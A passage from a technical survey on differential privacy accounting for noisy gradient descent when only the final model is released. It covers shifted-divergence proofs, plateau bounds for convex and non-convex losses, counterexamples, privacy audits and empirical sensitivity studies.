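The Rényi divergence of order α between two Gaussians with standard deviation ν and means a distance a apart is αa²/(2ν²). If the divergence between an algorithm's output distributions is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the algorithm is (r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differentially private.

With full-dataset gradients, replacing one record changes gₜ by at most 2L/m, so the divergence for one update is at most 2αL²/(m²σ²). Divergences add up over steps, so the bound for T updates is 2αL²T/(m²σ²). An attacker who sees every model can learn this much, because each new model is another noisy reading of the gradient. Someone who sees only the last model may learn far less. If training used the replaced record only in the first of 1,000 updates, the noise from all 1,000 updates hides its effect.

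Keeping the intermediate models secret does not by itself stop the privacy loss from growing with the number of steps. If the loss is linear and the region has no boundary, T full-dataset updates can move the two runs 2ηLT/m apart, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of ησ√T. The ratio of the distance to the noise is 2L√T/(mσ), the same as under standard accounting. The privacy loss levels off only if something limits the distance between the runs, such as strong convexity or a boundary.

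In this linear case, output perturbation after T noiseless updates would need noise of the same size, ησ√T, to give the same guarantee. The two methods therefore leave equal noise in directions where the loss does not curve. Where the loss curves upwards, later updates shrink the earlier noise, so noisy training leaves less noise in the final model than output perturbation does.

### A divergence that allows a shift

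Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, introduced a proof that gradually converts a distance between two runs into a divergence. They track both with the shifted divergence D_α^(z)(P‖Q), which is the smallest value of D_α(P′‖Q) over all distributions P′ obtained from P by moving each outcome at most z. With z = 0 it is the ordinary Rényi divergence, so the proof has to end with a shift of zero.

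The contraction lemma covers the gradient step. Let ψ and ψ′ be updates with an expansion factor of at most 1 that never send the same point to places more than s apart. Then

D_α^(z+s)(ψ(X)‖ψ′(X′)) ≤ D_α^(z)(X‖X′).

The allowed shift grows by s, but the divergence does not grow. The value of s is 0 for a shared record and at most 2ηL for the replaced record. The proof of the lemma starts from the random variable Y within z of X that achieves the shifted divergence. Applying ψ′ to both Y and X′ cannot make them easier to tell apart, and ψ(X) lies within z + s of ψ′(Y).

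The shift-reduction lemma covers the noise. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each run reduces the allowed shift by any chosen amount a, at a cost of αa²/(2ν²):

D_α^(z)(X + noise‖X′ + noise) ≤ D_α^(z+a)(X‖X′) + αa²/(2ν²).

For z = 0, let W be the shift, with length at most a, and write X + noise as (X + W) + (noise − W). An observer who saw the two parts separately could tell the runs apart at least as well as one who saw only their sum. The first part accounts for the shifted divergence. The second accounts for the added term, because it compares Gaussian noise with a copy shifted by at most a.

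Take two updates with η = 0.1, L = 1, noise of 0.1 in each parameter and α = 2. The replaced record comes first, and each addition of noise removes half of the shift:

| Stage | Allowed shift | Bound on the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting point | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient step on the replaced record | 0.2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient step on a shared record | 0.1 | 1 |
| Noise | 0 | 2 |

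An attacker who saw both models would face a divergence of up to 4, compared with up to 2 for the last model alone. Both figures are exact for a linear loss. In that case, an attacker who starts from even odds can identify the right dataset 84% of the time from both models and 76% from the last one. If the second gradient step has an expansion factor of 0.9, the best split of the shift lowers the bound for the last model from 2 to 1.79.

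Over a whole run, the bound is (α/2) · Σₜ aₜ²/νₜ², where aₜ is the shift removed at update t and νₜ is the noise added at that update. The total amount removed can never exceed the shift added so far, and it must equal the total shift by the end of the run.

Output perturbation is the special case that adds all the noise in the final update. Nothing can reduce the shift before then, so k visits to the replaced record build it up to 2kηL. Removing this shift with the final noise gives a divergence of α(2kηL)²/(2ν²), which is the divergence for Gaussian noise at sensitivity Δ = 2kηL. The lemmas also allow other noise distributions, so the same argument covers exponential noise with δ = 0.

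### Records used early gain more protection

For a single pass over m records, one at a time, Feldman and colleagues assume a convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth loss and steps of at most 2/β. For the record in position t, they prove a divergence of at most

2αL²/(σ²(m + 1 − t)).

The proof spreads the shift of 2ηL evenly over the m + 1 − t updates that remain. The order of the records can be public. With 60,000 records, the bound for the first record is 60,000 times smaller than the bound for the last.

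The last record gets no extra protection, however, and a guarantee for the whole dataset has to cover it. Adding noise with the same total variance once at the end would protect every record as well as the first. Adding noise at every step protects late records less, but it gives every record some protection even if the intermediate models leak.

Feldman and colleagues suggest placing public records at the end. With 100 of them, at least 101 additions of noise protect each private record, so the program can use about a tenth as much noise. Another option is to stop after a random number of updates, which gives every record a bound of 4αL² ln m/(mσ²) if σ ≥ L√(2α(α − 1)). Because of this condition on σ, random stopping doesn't improve ε for a single model, but it helps when the data holder trains many models on the same records. Training about m models then gives the same privacy loss as training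 one, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the noise for output perturbation has to grow with the square root of the number of models.

### Strongly convex losses

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the divergence levels off for full-dataset gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses. Let G be the largest difference between two records' gradients at the same parameters, which is at most 2L. For γ = G = 1, steps below 1/β, a suitable Gaussian starting point and noise of variance 2ητ² per update, their bound is of order

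(α/(τ²m²)) · (1 − e^(−ηT/2)).

Chourasia and colleagues treat each update as a short continuous diffusion. The difference between the two datasets' gradients increases the divergence at a limited rate, while the noise reduces it at a rate that rises with the divergence. The privacy loss therefore levels off, so training can continue until the optimisation error is small. They reach the optimal error rate with on the order of m ln m gradient computations.

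Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended this to mini-batches. A direct extension treats each batch as if it were the whole dataset and gives a bound of

(αG²/(γτ²b²)) · (1 − e^(−γηk/2))

after k passes. This levels off, but at a very high value, because it ignores the protection from updates on other batches.

Their better bound applies to a fixed order of batches and steps below 2/(γ + β). Let B = m/b be the number of batches, h = B/2 rounded down, and c = 1 − ηγ. Define

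A(j) = (αηG²/(4τ²b²)) · c^(2(j−1))/(1 + c² + … + c^(2(j−1))).

For a record in batch j₀, counting from 0, the divergence after k passes is at most

A(h) · (1 − c^(2(k−1)(B−h)))/(1 − c^(2(B−h))) + A(B − j₀).

The first term covers earlier passes and the second covers the most recent visit. Ye and Shokri illustrate the bound with 50 records, batches of 2, η = 0.02, γ = 1, β = 4, G = 4 and τ² = 4. At α = 10 and 100 passes, standard accounting gives 5 and the direct extension gives 6.3. The better bound is 0.058 for the last batch and 0.009 for the first.

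Ye and Shokri also analyze training on random batches, where the sampling adds further protection. They note that standard accounting has little disadvantage if training converges within a few passes.

### Convex losses on a bounded region

*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* replaced strong convexity with a boundary. For a convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth loss on a region of diameter D, steps of at most 2/β and random batches of b records, it proves a divergence of at most a constant times

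(αL²/(m²σ²)) · min{T, Dm/(Lη)}.

The theorem also needs b < m/5, bσ > 8√2 · L and an α that is not too large. If the resulting ε is at most about 1, and δ is not extremely small, ε is of order

(L/(mσ)) · √(min{T, Dm/(Lη)} · ln(1/δ)).

The proof looks only at the last N updates. Whatever happened earlier, the two models are then at most D apart. The proof splits the noise into two independent parts with σ₁² + σ₂² = σ². One part hides the replaced record during the last N updates, and the other removes the shift of D. The total cost is

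N · S + αD²/(2η²σ₁²N),

where S is the divergence of one noisy update on a random batch, with noise σ₂. A larger N raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best choice is of order Dm/(Lη).

The bound is tight up to a constant factor. In the paper's lower-bound example, every loss is zero except one linear loss in one of the two datasets. The two runs are random walks on an interval, and one of them has a slight drift. The drift takes on the order of Dm/(Lη) updates to carry that run across the interval, after which the boundary stops the runs from separating further. The example assumes that the noise alone doesn't spread the runs across the whole interval in that many updates.

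Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, sharpened these results and gave explicit constants. They construct a third run that starts at one run's model partway through training and ends at the other run's final model. This lets them compare the whole range of possible attacks without losing some precision by going through Rényi divergence. They express the guarantee as a number μ, which means that telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. Balle and Wang's exact condition, with μ in place of Δ/σ, converts this guarantee to ε and δ.

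For T updates with full-dataset gradients, their paper gives:

| Assumptions | Bound on μ |
|---|---|
| Standard accounting, any loss | G√T/(mσ) |
| γ-strongly convex, β-smooth, η < 2/β | (G/(mσ)) · √[((1 + c)/(1 − c)) · ((1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T))] |
| Convex, β-smooth, diameter D, η ≤ 2/β, T ≥ Dm/(ηG) | (1/σ) · √[3GD/(ηm) + (G²/m²)⌈Dm/(ηG)⌉] |

Here c is the larger of |1 − ηγ| and |1 − ηβ|, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The strongly convex formula is exact for η ≤ 2/(β + γ) and halves the earlier Rényi bounds. The formula for a bounded region is within a constant factor of the best possible, and it gives a tighter bound than standard accounting once T exceeds about 4Dm/(ηG).

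### A worked comparison

Consider unpenalised logistic regression with 1,000 records of length at most 1 and weights in a ball of radius 1, so that G = 2 and D = 2. Let η = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column of the table treats the same run as output perturbation, counting only the noise in the final update and using D as the sensitivity.

| Full-dataset updates | ε, standard accounting | ε, last-model guarantee | ε, final noise scaled to the diameter |
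|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 294 |
| 4,000 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 6.4 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 49 | 6.4 | 294 |

The last-model column uses the smaller of the standard and plateau bounds. The plateau bound becomes the smaller one only after 4,000 full passes, when ε is 6.4, which is already a weak guarantee.

Output perturbation scaled to the diameter could match ε = 6.4 by adding noise of 1.58 to each parameter at the end of training. Noisy training leaves much less noise in directions where the loss curves. With a curvature of 0.1, the accumulated noise settles at about 0.23. In a flat direction, it would reach 6.3 after 4,000 updates if the boundary didn't confine it, so it spreads over the whole region.

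Lowering the plateau to ε = 0.83 would take 6.3 times as much noise. Even with curvature 0.1, each parameter would then have noise of about 1.45 before allowing for the boundary, but the whole weight vector can have length at most 1. So unless the loss has substantial curvature, the plateau gives little guarantee of strong privacy for a model that is still useful.

If we add a quadratic penalty with λ = 0.1, the strongly convex formula gives ε = 0.34 for any number of updates, with no boundary. Standard accounting reaches this value after 19 updates.

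The penalty also greatly reduces the noise that output perturbation needs. The sensitivity is now 2/(λm) = 0.02, so the same guarantee needs noise of 0.23 per parameter. Noisy training leaves the same amount of noise in a direction with curvature 0.1, the smallest possible, and 0.13 in a direction with curvature 0.35, the largest possible. It therefore leaves less noise than output perturbation only in directions with curvature above 0.1.

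Bok and colleagues tested their accounting on penalised logistic regression with MNIST, using batches in a fixed order and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Passes | ε, standard accounting | ε, earlier Rényi bound | ε, Bok and colleagues | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 91.4% |

The new values are still rising at 200 passes, and the last 150 passes add only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison also somewhat favors the last-model bounds, because standard accounting for a fixed order cannot use random sampling, which would lower ε for ordinary DP-SGD.

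### Least squares and gradient-free training

*High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies one pass of noisy SGD on penalised least squares without clipping. It approximates the run by a continuous process whose distribution is Gaussian at every moment, which gives formulas for the privacy loss. In a simulation with 1,000 parameters and 1,500 records, the privacy loss from releasing only the last model rose and then levelled off. At similar prediction error, this privacy loss was below Ye and Shokri's bound for clipped training. The formulas also cover releasing several models or their average.

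These values are estimates and do not guarantee privacy. Lin and colleagues prove that the prediction errors of the two processes agree when there are many parameters, but they only conjecture that the full distributions agree. They also searched for the worst pair of records only within their simulated dataset, while differential privacy must hold for every possible pair.

Gradient-free training estimates the slope of the loss along a random direction u from the loss at two nearby points, w + ξu and w − ξu. It uses much less memory than computing a gradient for each record, and researchers have used it to privately fine-tune language models with over 60 billion parameters. Adding noise only along u preserves more accuracy than adding it in every direction. But the shift-reduction lemma requires noise in every direction, and the contraction lemma requires an expansion factor that holds with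 certainty, which these random updates don't have.

Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, use K perpendicular directions per update, with most of the noise along them and a little in every direction. Their proof constructs an intermediate run and adds to δ the small probability that an update expands distances too much. For smooth, strongly convex losses on a ball of radius R, with slopes clipped at C, ε is of order

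(C/(mσ)) · √(ln(1/δ) · min{T, βRm√d/(KC)}).

Using more directions lowers the plateau, a benefit that standard accounting doesn't capture. However, this formula requires a large K. With a million parameters, 1,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁶, γ = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, Chien and colleagues' condition requires about 18,000 directions per update, and each direction takes two loss evaluations per record. The formula also doesn't cover language models, whose losses are not convex.

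### What the data holder must guarantee

The intermediate models have to stay secret. This rules out publishing checkpoints or training curves, and also ordinary federated learning, in which participants exchange intermediate updates. If a checkpoint leaks, standard accounting still applies. In the worked example with 10,000 updates, ε would then be 11 instead of 6.4, so it makes sense to report both. Output perturbation has no such fallback, because its checkpoints contain no noise.

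Without strong convexity, the program must project the weights onto a bounded region after every update. The data holder must choose this region without looking at the private data. For long runs, μ grows roughly with the square root of D, so a larger region weakens the guarantee, but a region that is too small may exclude the best model.

As before, the constants L (or G) and β must hold for every possible record, as must γ where the proof uses it, and step sizes must be at most 2/β. Clipping is generally safe only for the linear models discussed earlier.

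The training code also has to match the theorem. A bound for random batches does not cover batches taken in a fixed order, and the plateau for the last model does not apply to an average of all the models. These proofs also do not cover step sizes that adapt to earlier gradients. They require fresh noise at each update, so they do not cover Watkins and Arora's version of objective perturbation.

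## Releasing only the last model of a noisily trained neural network

For convex losses, keeping the intermediate models secret can stop the privacy loss from growing as training continues. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, two groups have proved bounds that also level off, but these bounds are useful only if the weights stay in a region that is small compared with the noise. There is also a counterexample in which the last model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. It is consistent with the bounds because its weights need a far larger region.

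### A bound that needs only clipping and a boundary

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, study DP-SGD that projects the weights onto a region of diameter D after every update. Let C be the clipping length, ν the standard deviation of the noise that each update adds to each parameter, and q the probability that a given record is in the batch. Just before the noise arrives, the two models are at most D + 2ηC apart. For a fixed ε, let θ be the δ that Gaussian noise of size ν gives at that distance. There are then two cases for each update:

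- With probability 1 − q, the batch leaves out the replaced record. Both runs apply the same update, and the noise multiplies the current δ by at most θ.
- With probability q, the batch includes the replaced record. The proof assumes the worst, that the two runs have become completely distinguishable, and the noise then brings δ back down to θ.

Together these give δₜ ≤ (1 − q)θδₜ₋₁ + qθ, a bound that levels off at qθ/(1 − (1 − q)θ). The argument needs neither convexity nor smoothness. In one example, with D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, ν = 1 and q = 0.001, δ levels off at about 0.0014 for ε = 3. Requiring δ = 10⁻⁵ raises ε to about 11.

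If every batch contains every record, the limit is θ, the guarantee given by output perturbation scaled to slightly more than the region's diameter. Sampling helps only a little. When δ is much smaller than q, a limit of δ requires θ to be about δ/q, so the noise from a single update must still mask a shift across the whole region. Asoodeh and Diaz also tried replacing the boundary with a quadratic penalty but could not show that the resulting bound levels off.

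### Spending the noise of many updates

Chien and Li use the noise from more than one update, at the price of assuming that the loss is β-smooth. For full-dataset gradients, their proof works as follows:

1. Bound the distance between the runs at some update τ, using the growth recursion with factor c = 1 + ηβ and the two caps 2ηCτ and D. Call the smallest of these limits r.
2. From update τ onwards, split the variance of each noise draw into a share uₜ and a share 1 − uₜ.
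3. Use the first share to hide the replaced record's effect on that update.
4. Use the second share to remove part of the distance r, with the shifted-divergence argument from the convex case. Since the remaining distance can grow by a factor of c at every update, noise that arrives later removes less of the original distance.

The Rényi divergence of order α between the last models is then at most

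(α/(2ν²)) · [Σₜ (2ηC/m)²/uₜ + r²/Σₜ (1 − uₜ)c^(−2(t−τ+1))],

where both sums run from t = τ to T − 1. Any choice of τ and the shares gives a valid bound. For long runs r equals D, and the best choice gives, apart from rounding τ to a whole number,

(α/(2ν²)) · (2 + ηβ)(ηβD² + 4ηCD/m).

For convex losses, the proof can use c = 1, which removes both terms containing ηβ and leaves 8ηCD/m. This term shrinks as the dataset grows, but ηβD² does not. Chien and Li point out that their bound goes to zero as m grows, unlike a related bound by Kong and Ribero. For non-convex losses, Chien and Li's bound goes to zero only if the number of updates stays fixed, and the plateau stays above zero.

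Their small numerical example has m = 5, C = 2, D = 1, η = 0.1, β = 1 and ν = 1. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the bounds are:

| Bound | Divergence of order α | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accounting, 1,000 updates | 3.2α | 15.3 |
| Output perturbation scaled to D | 0.5α | 5.3 |
| Plateau for smooth non-convex losses | 0.27α | 3.8 |
| Plateau for smooth convex losses | 0.16α | 2.9 |

The privacy bound for non-convex losses levels off, and after 86 updates it is tighter than the bound from standard accounting. But each update adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter, and the parameters are confined to a region 1 across, so the released model is mostly noise.

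The earlier DP-SGD example from Abadi and colleagues is a more realistic setting, with 1% sampling, a noise multiplier of 4 and a standard ε of about 1.26. With 60,000 records, C = 1, η = 0.1 and the generous assumptions that β = 1 and D = 1, the noise per parameter is ν = 0.1 × 4/600, or about 0.00067. In the mini-batch version of Chien and Li's theorem, removing the distance D still adds at least α(c² − 1)D²/(2ν²) to the bound, which therefore levels off at an ε of more than 236,000. Standard accounting would reach that ε only after more than ten billion updates. Asoodeh and Diaz's bound levels off at an ε of about 1.6 million.

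Lowering Chien and Li's plateau to ε = 8 would require noise of about 0.32 per parameter. In a network with a million parameters, every update would then add a noise vector of length about 320 to weights confined to a ball of radius 0.5. The proved plateaus are therefore far above the ε given by standard accounting at any setting that trains a useful network.

The plateau is so high because of the growth factor. Later noise counts for less, so the whole run removes at most as much distance as 1/(c² − 1) updates of undiscounted noise, or about five updates in both examples. Once ηβ exceeds 0.41, this limit falls below one update, and the bound is worse than output perturbation scaled to the diameter. Measurements of ordinary network training put ηβ at about 2, although DP-SGD may behave differently.

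Chien and Li also cover losses whose gradients change more abruptly than smoothness allows. As the condition is relaxed towards allowing jumps in the gradient, their bound approaches the better of standard accounting and output perturbation, so it offers no gain for networks with ReLU units. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) gives a simpler bound for mini-batches and smooth non-convex losses. Its plateau grows with D², rather than with D as in the convex case. The main term comes from using the noise of one update to mask a difference as large as the whole diameter, enlarged by a factor of 1 + ηβ, so this bound is also slightly worse than output perturbation.

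### A loss that records the whole run

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss for which secrecy of the intermediate models gives no extra protection. The model has one parameter w, and the records are numbers. One dataset contains only zeros, and the other also contains a single 1. An attacker who saw every update would have a series of noisy readings, each centred on 1 if the batch contained the extra record and on 0 otherwise. The best test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of these readings, which measure how much better each one fits the dataset with the extra record. Annamalai's loss makes training do this sum itself. After the first update, each step works as follows:

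1. Round w to the nearest 10. The rounded value is the score so far, and the remainder is the latest noisy reading.
2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of that reading, allowing for the chance that the batch left out the extra record.
3. Multiply the ratio by 1,000, round it to a multiple of 10, and add it to the score.
4. Remove the old reading. The new batch and the new noise supply the next one.

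For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, every batch includes all the records, and w is 1,230.8. The score is 1,230 and the reading is 0.8. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.3, which adds 300 to the score, so the next model is 1,530 plus a new reading. After training, the attacker repeats the first three steps on the final model and divides the score by 1,000. Apart from rounding, the result is the sum that the best test on all the intermediate models would use.

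Clipping makes this harder because it limits each record's gradient to length 1, while the score may have to change by hundreds. Annamalai therefore spreads the change over the whole batch, with each record contributing a tiny part. The experiments used an odd dataset of 10 billion zeros, but the DP-SGD guarantee has to cover it too.

Annamalai trained 10,000 models, half on each dataset, and estimated ε from how well the attack distinguished the two groups. The estimates matched standard accounting for values of ε from 1 to 10. They had no confidence intervals, but the argument for the construction does not depend on the estimates. The construction rules out any general theorem that lowers ε for DP-SGD just because the intermediate models are secret. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses, such as cross-entropy in a ReLU network, can leak as much.

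### Attacks on the last model

A privacy audit estimates leakage by training many models with and without a chosen record and trying to tell the two groups apart. If this attack has a false-alarm rate of x and misses a share y of the models trained with the record, the μ of the Gaussian guarantee introduced earlier must be at least Φ⁻¹(1 − x) − Φ⁻¹(y). If x and y are both 5%, μ is at least about 3.3. An audit therefore gives a lower bound on ε, while accounting gives an upper bound.

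Earlier audits of the last model usually planted a mislabelled image and checked the model's loss on it. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, planted gradients instead. Before training, their attacker chooses one parameter and a gradient of length C that changes only that parameter. The program adds this gradient at fixed updates, and the attacker then checks how far the parameter has moved from its starting value. The attacker knows the starting model and the batches but not the intermediate models.

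The experiments used a convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million, both trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The noise multiplier was 4, and each audit used 5,000 trained models. With the planted gradient in all 250 updates, standard accounting gives an ε of about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the measured lower bounds matched this for both networks. The attack works because a large network spreads its ordinary gradients over so many parameters that they hardly affect the chosen one. On a 68-parameter network for housing data, a randomly chosen parameter no longer gave a tight result, so the attacker had to simulate training first and pick the parameter that moved least.

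Cebere and colleagues also inserted the gradient only at every fifth or every 25th update, and trained for 1,250 or 6,250 updates so that it still appeared 250 times. Standard accounting still gives an ε of 24 because it does not count the noise added in between. If the other updates did nothing but add noise, ε would fall to about 8.6 and 3.3, respectively. The measured values were below 24, and lower with the longer gap, but still well above those from the mislabelled-image attack.

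The match at every update is less certain than it looks because Cebere and colleagues chose the attack's threshold on the same models that they used for the confidence limits. They argued that this was harmless because differential privacy holds for every threshold, but Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that choosing the best threshold this way inflates the lower bound. When they recomputed the results of several earlier audits, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% smaller. The main conclusion still holds because a constant gradient at every update is the linear case from the previous section, where secrecy does not help.

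#### Batch size against noise

The gap for less frequent gradients could mean that keeping the intermediate models secret helps, or that the attack is too weak. A stronger attacker could make the first gradient influence all the later ones. To test this, Cebere and colleagues designed the loss as well as the gradient for a model with one parameter.

The planted gradient appears only in the first update and shifts the parameter by C. Every later update pushes the parameter as hard as clipping allows, in one direction if the parameter is above C/2 and in the other if it is below. The position after the first update therefore determines where the model goes, much as it does for the two-valley loss in the analysis of training without noise.

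The experiments ran for 25 updates, with batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers from 1 to 8. After averaging over a batch of b records, the push can still be as large as C, while the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/b. With batches of 16, the later noise hardly blurred the first position, and the measured ε stayed at the accounting value for every noise level. With small batches and more noise, the measured ε fell and then levelled off above zero.

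Keeping the intermediate models secret may therefore help when batches are small relative to the noise, but less than for convex loss functions, where the privacy loss from a record used only in the first update can fall towards zero. The measured drop does not prove a better guarantee even for small batches, because a loss function other than this one might leak more. This loss function cancels the benefit of secrecy for batches of hundreds or thousands of records, which are common in private training.

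### Why the results do not conflict

| Result | Region | Loss | Noise | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asoodeh and Diaz | Bounded | Any, with clipping | Must be large relative to D | Privacy loss levels off |
| Chien and Li | Bounded | Smooth, or a weaker version of it | Must be large relative to D√(ηβ) | Privacy loss levels off |
| Annamalai | Unbounded | Chosen to store the score | Small relative to the score | None |
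| Cebere and colleagues, designed loss | Unbounded | Chosen to push the runs apart | Small relative to the batch | None |

Chien and Li attribute the difference to smoothness, because Annamalai's gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes. Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because Asoodeh and Diaz's theorem allows jumps. Cebere and colleagues also note that the jump in their own loss is not essential.

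The size of the region relative to the noise matters more. In Annamalai's construction, a total log-likelihood ratio of 4 takes up 4,000 units of the parameter's range, while the noise in the example above has a standard deviation of 1. Confining w to an interval 4,000 units long would leave the attack almost intact. The theorem of Asoodeh and Diaz would then apply, but its bound would level off at an ε of about 8 million.

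Noise large enough to move a model across the whole region in a few updates erases whatever the model has learned. When the noise is much smaller, a non-convex loss can preserve a record's early effect for a very long time. Useful training needs small noise, so none of these bounds can show that a usable network leaks less than the limit from standard privacy accounting.

### An estimate based on linear losses

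The counterexamples use losses that nobody would choose for real training. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, therefore proposed an estimate for ordinary networks, which treats every loss as linear. Each time a record joins a batch, it then adds the same gradient to the model, whatever the current weights are. After T updates with sampling probability q and noise multiplier z, and after rescaling, the attacker has to distinguish

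Binomial(T, q) + N(0, z²T) from N(0, z²T).

The first distribution includes the record and the second does not. For linear losses, the resulting ε is an exact guarantee for the last model under the add-or-remove relation. For neural networks, it is only an estimate, and it is never higher than the ε from standard accounting.

Steinke and colleagues compared it with attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on Gemma 2, a language model that they fine-tuned on a set of conversations called PersonaChat:

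| Model | Batch size | ε, standard accounting | ε, linear estimate | ε, best attack | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 79.5% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% accuracy |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | Perplexity 24.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | Perplexity 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Perplexity 24.8 |

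Smaller batches raise the standard ε a lot but hardly change the linear estimate, the success of the attacks or the quality of the model. This suggests that private training may rely on very large batches partly because of the accounting method. The evidence is inconclusive because the attacks' results are far below both columns, and the success of a better attack might depend on batch size.

The estimate can be too low. With three updates, q = 0.1, z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives ε = 2.22. Adding a quadratic penalty that halves the parameter at each update raises the true value to 2.27. In a wider search over penalties of this kind, the true value exceeded the estimate by at most 3%.

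The estimate fails completely for other constructions. In one, an artificial penalty enlarges each parameter's value and moves it to the next parameter at every update. The last model therefore holds a separate noisy reading from every update, and the true ε comes close to the value given by standard accounting. Steinke and colleagues got the same result without a penalty by choosing the other training records maliciously. They write that heuristics "cannot replace rigorous theoretical analyses".

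### When the measured ε is close to zero

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, try to reduce the measured ε itself by adding a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual records during training. The score used to decide whether to drop a record may depend on the other records only through the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbouring after filtering and the standard guarantee does not change.

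With the filter, attacks that plant unusual images measured an ε of about zero, and the model lost little accuracy. The proved ε did not change. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered training leaks less or current attacks miss something. They say the measured ε reflects vulnerability to current attacks and is not a formal guarantee. The filter targets exactly the kind of record that these attacks plant, so a measured ε near zero is weak evidence about the privacy of an ordinary record that stays in the training set.

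### What someone training a network can claim

The ε to report for a network trained with DP-SGD is the one from standard accounting, even if the intermediate checkpoints stay private. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that this accounting assumes every intermediate model is released because researchers do not know how to prove the guarantee otherwise. The exceptions are special cases such as convex losses and the bounded regions above. For the first CIFAR-10 model in the table, the reported guarantee would be ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under the add-or-remove relation. The report can also include the linear estimate of 6.3 and the attack result of 1.7 if it labels them as an estimate and a lower bound.

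A company could instead claim one of the bounds that plateau, but it would have to project the weights onto a fixed region after every update. To use Chien and Li's theorem, it would also have to prove a value of β that holds throughout that region. Even then, at usable noise levels, the resulting ε would be much higher than the standard one.

Fine-tuning can be an exception. If the program freezes a network that was pre-trained on public data and trains only its final layer, the private part of the training is softmax regression, so the convex bounds can apply. The program must also limit the length of the features entering that layer instead of clipping gradients, and meet the bounds' other conditions. Even then, the last-model guarantee improves on standard accounting only after enough updates. The audit again matched standard accounting when Cebere and colleagues trained only the final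 layer of a pre-trained AlexNet, with their planted gradient in every update.

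## Measuring sensitivity instead of proving it

Ordinary neural networks have no useful bound on Δ, and for convex losses the proven bound can be several times larger than the distances seen in practice. Sensitivity can instead be estimated by training on many pairs of neighbouring datasets and recording the largest distance between the two models in a pair. Scaling the noise to this estimate does not give differential privacy, because the estimate is only a lower limit on Δ and, if the pairs come from the private records, the amount of noise also depends on those records.

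### Distances in 120,000 trained models

Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained over 120,000 models to compare the effect of one record with that of the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the records. They used four two-class tasks: planes against birds from CIFAR-10, 3s against 5s from MNIST, high against low incomes in the Adult census data, and two forest types from Forest Covertype. On each task they trained logistic regression and a small ReLU network with one hidden layer. They made 23 to 99 variants of each dataset, each missing a different record, and trained on them with 100 to 160 seeds.

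Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing one training record did. A clustering algorithm applied to the weights grouped the models by seed and mixed the dataset variants together. In a few cases among the networks, changing one record moved the weights about as far as changing the seed.

For logistic regression, Hyland and Tople compared the distances measured at a fixed seed with the proven bound, 2kLη divided by the batch size. They report that the bound was 3.2 to 6.5 times the largest measured distance, mainly because gradient lengths were rarely close to the maximum, L, especially late in training.

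They then estimated an ε for SGD with no added noise, by treating the variation between seeds as if it were Gaussian noise. For σ they took the standard deviation of the weight that varied least, and put it into the classical Gaussian formula with δ = 1/m²:

| Task | Proven bound | Largest measured distance | σ from seeds | ε from the bound | ε from the measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
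| Planes and birds | 0.157 | 0.030 | 0.096 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST 3s and 5s | 0.252 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 73.8 | 17.7 |
| Adult | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 20.0 | 4.1 |
| Forest Covertype | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.072 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

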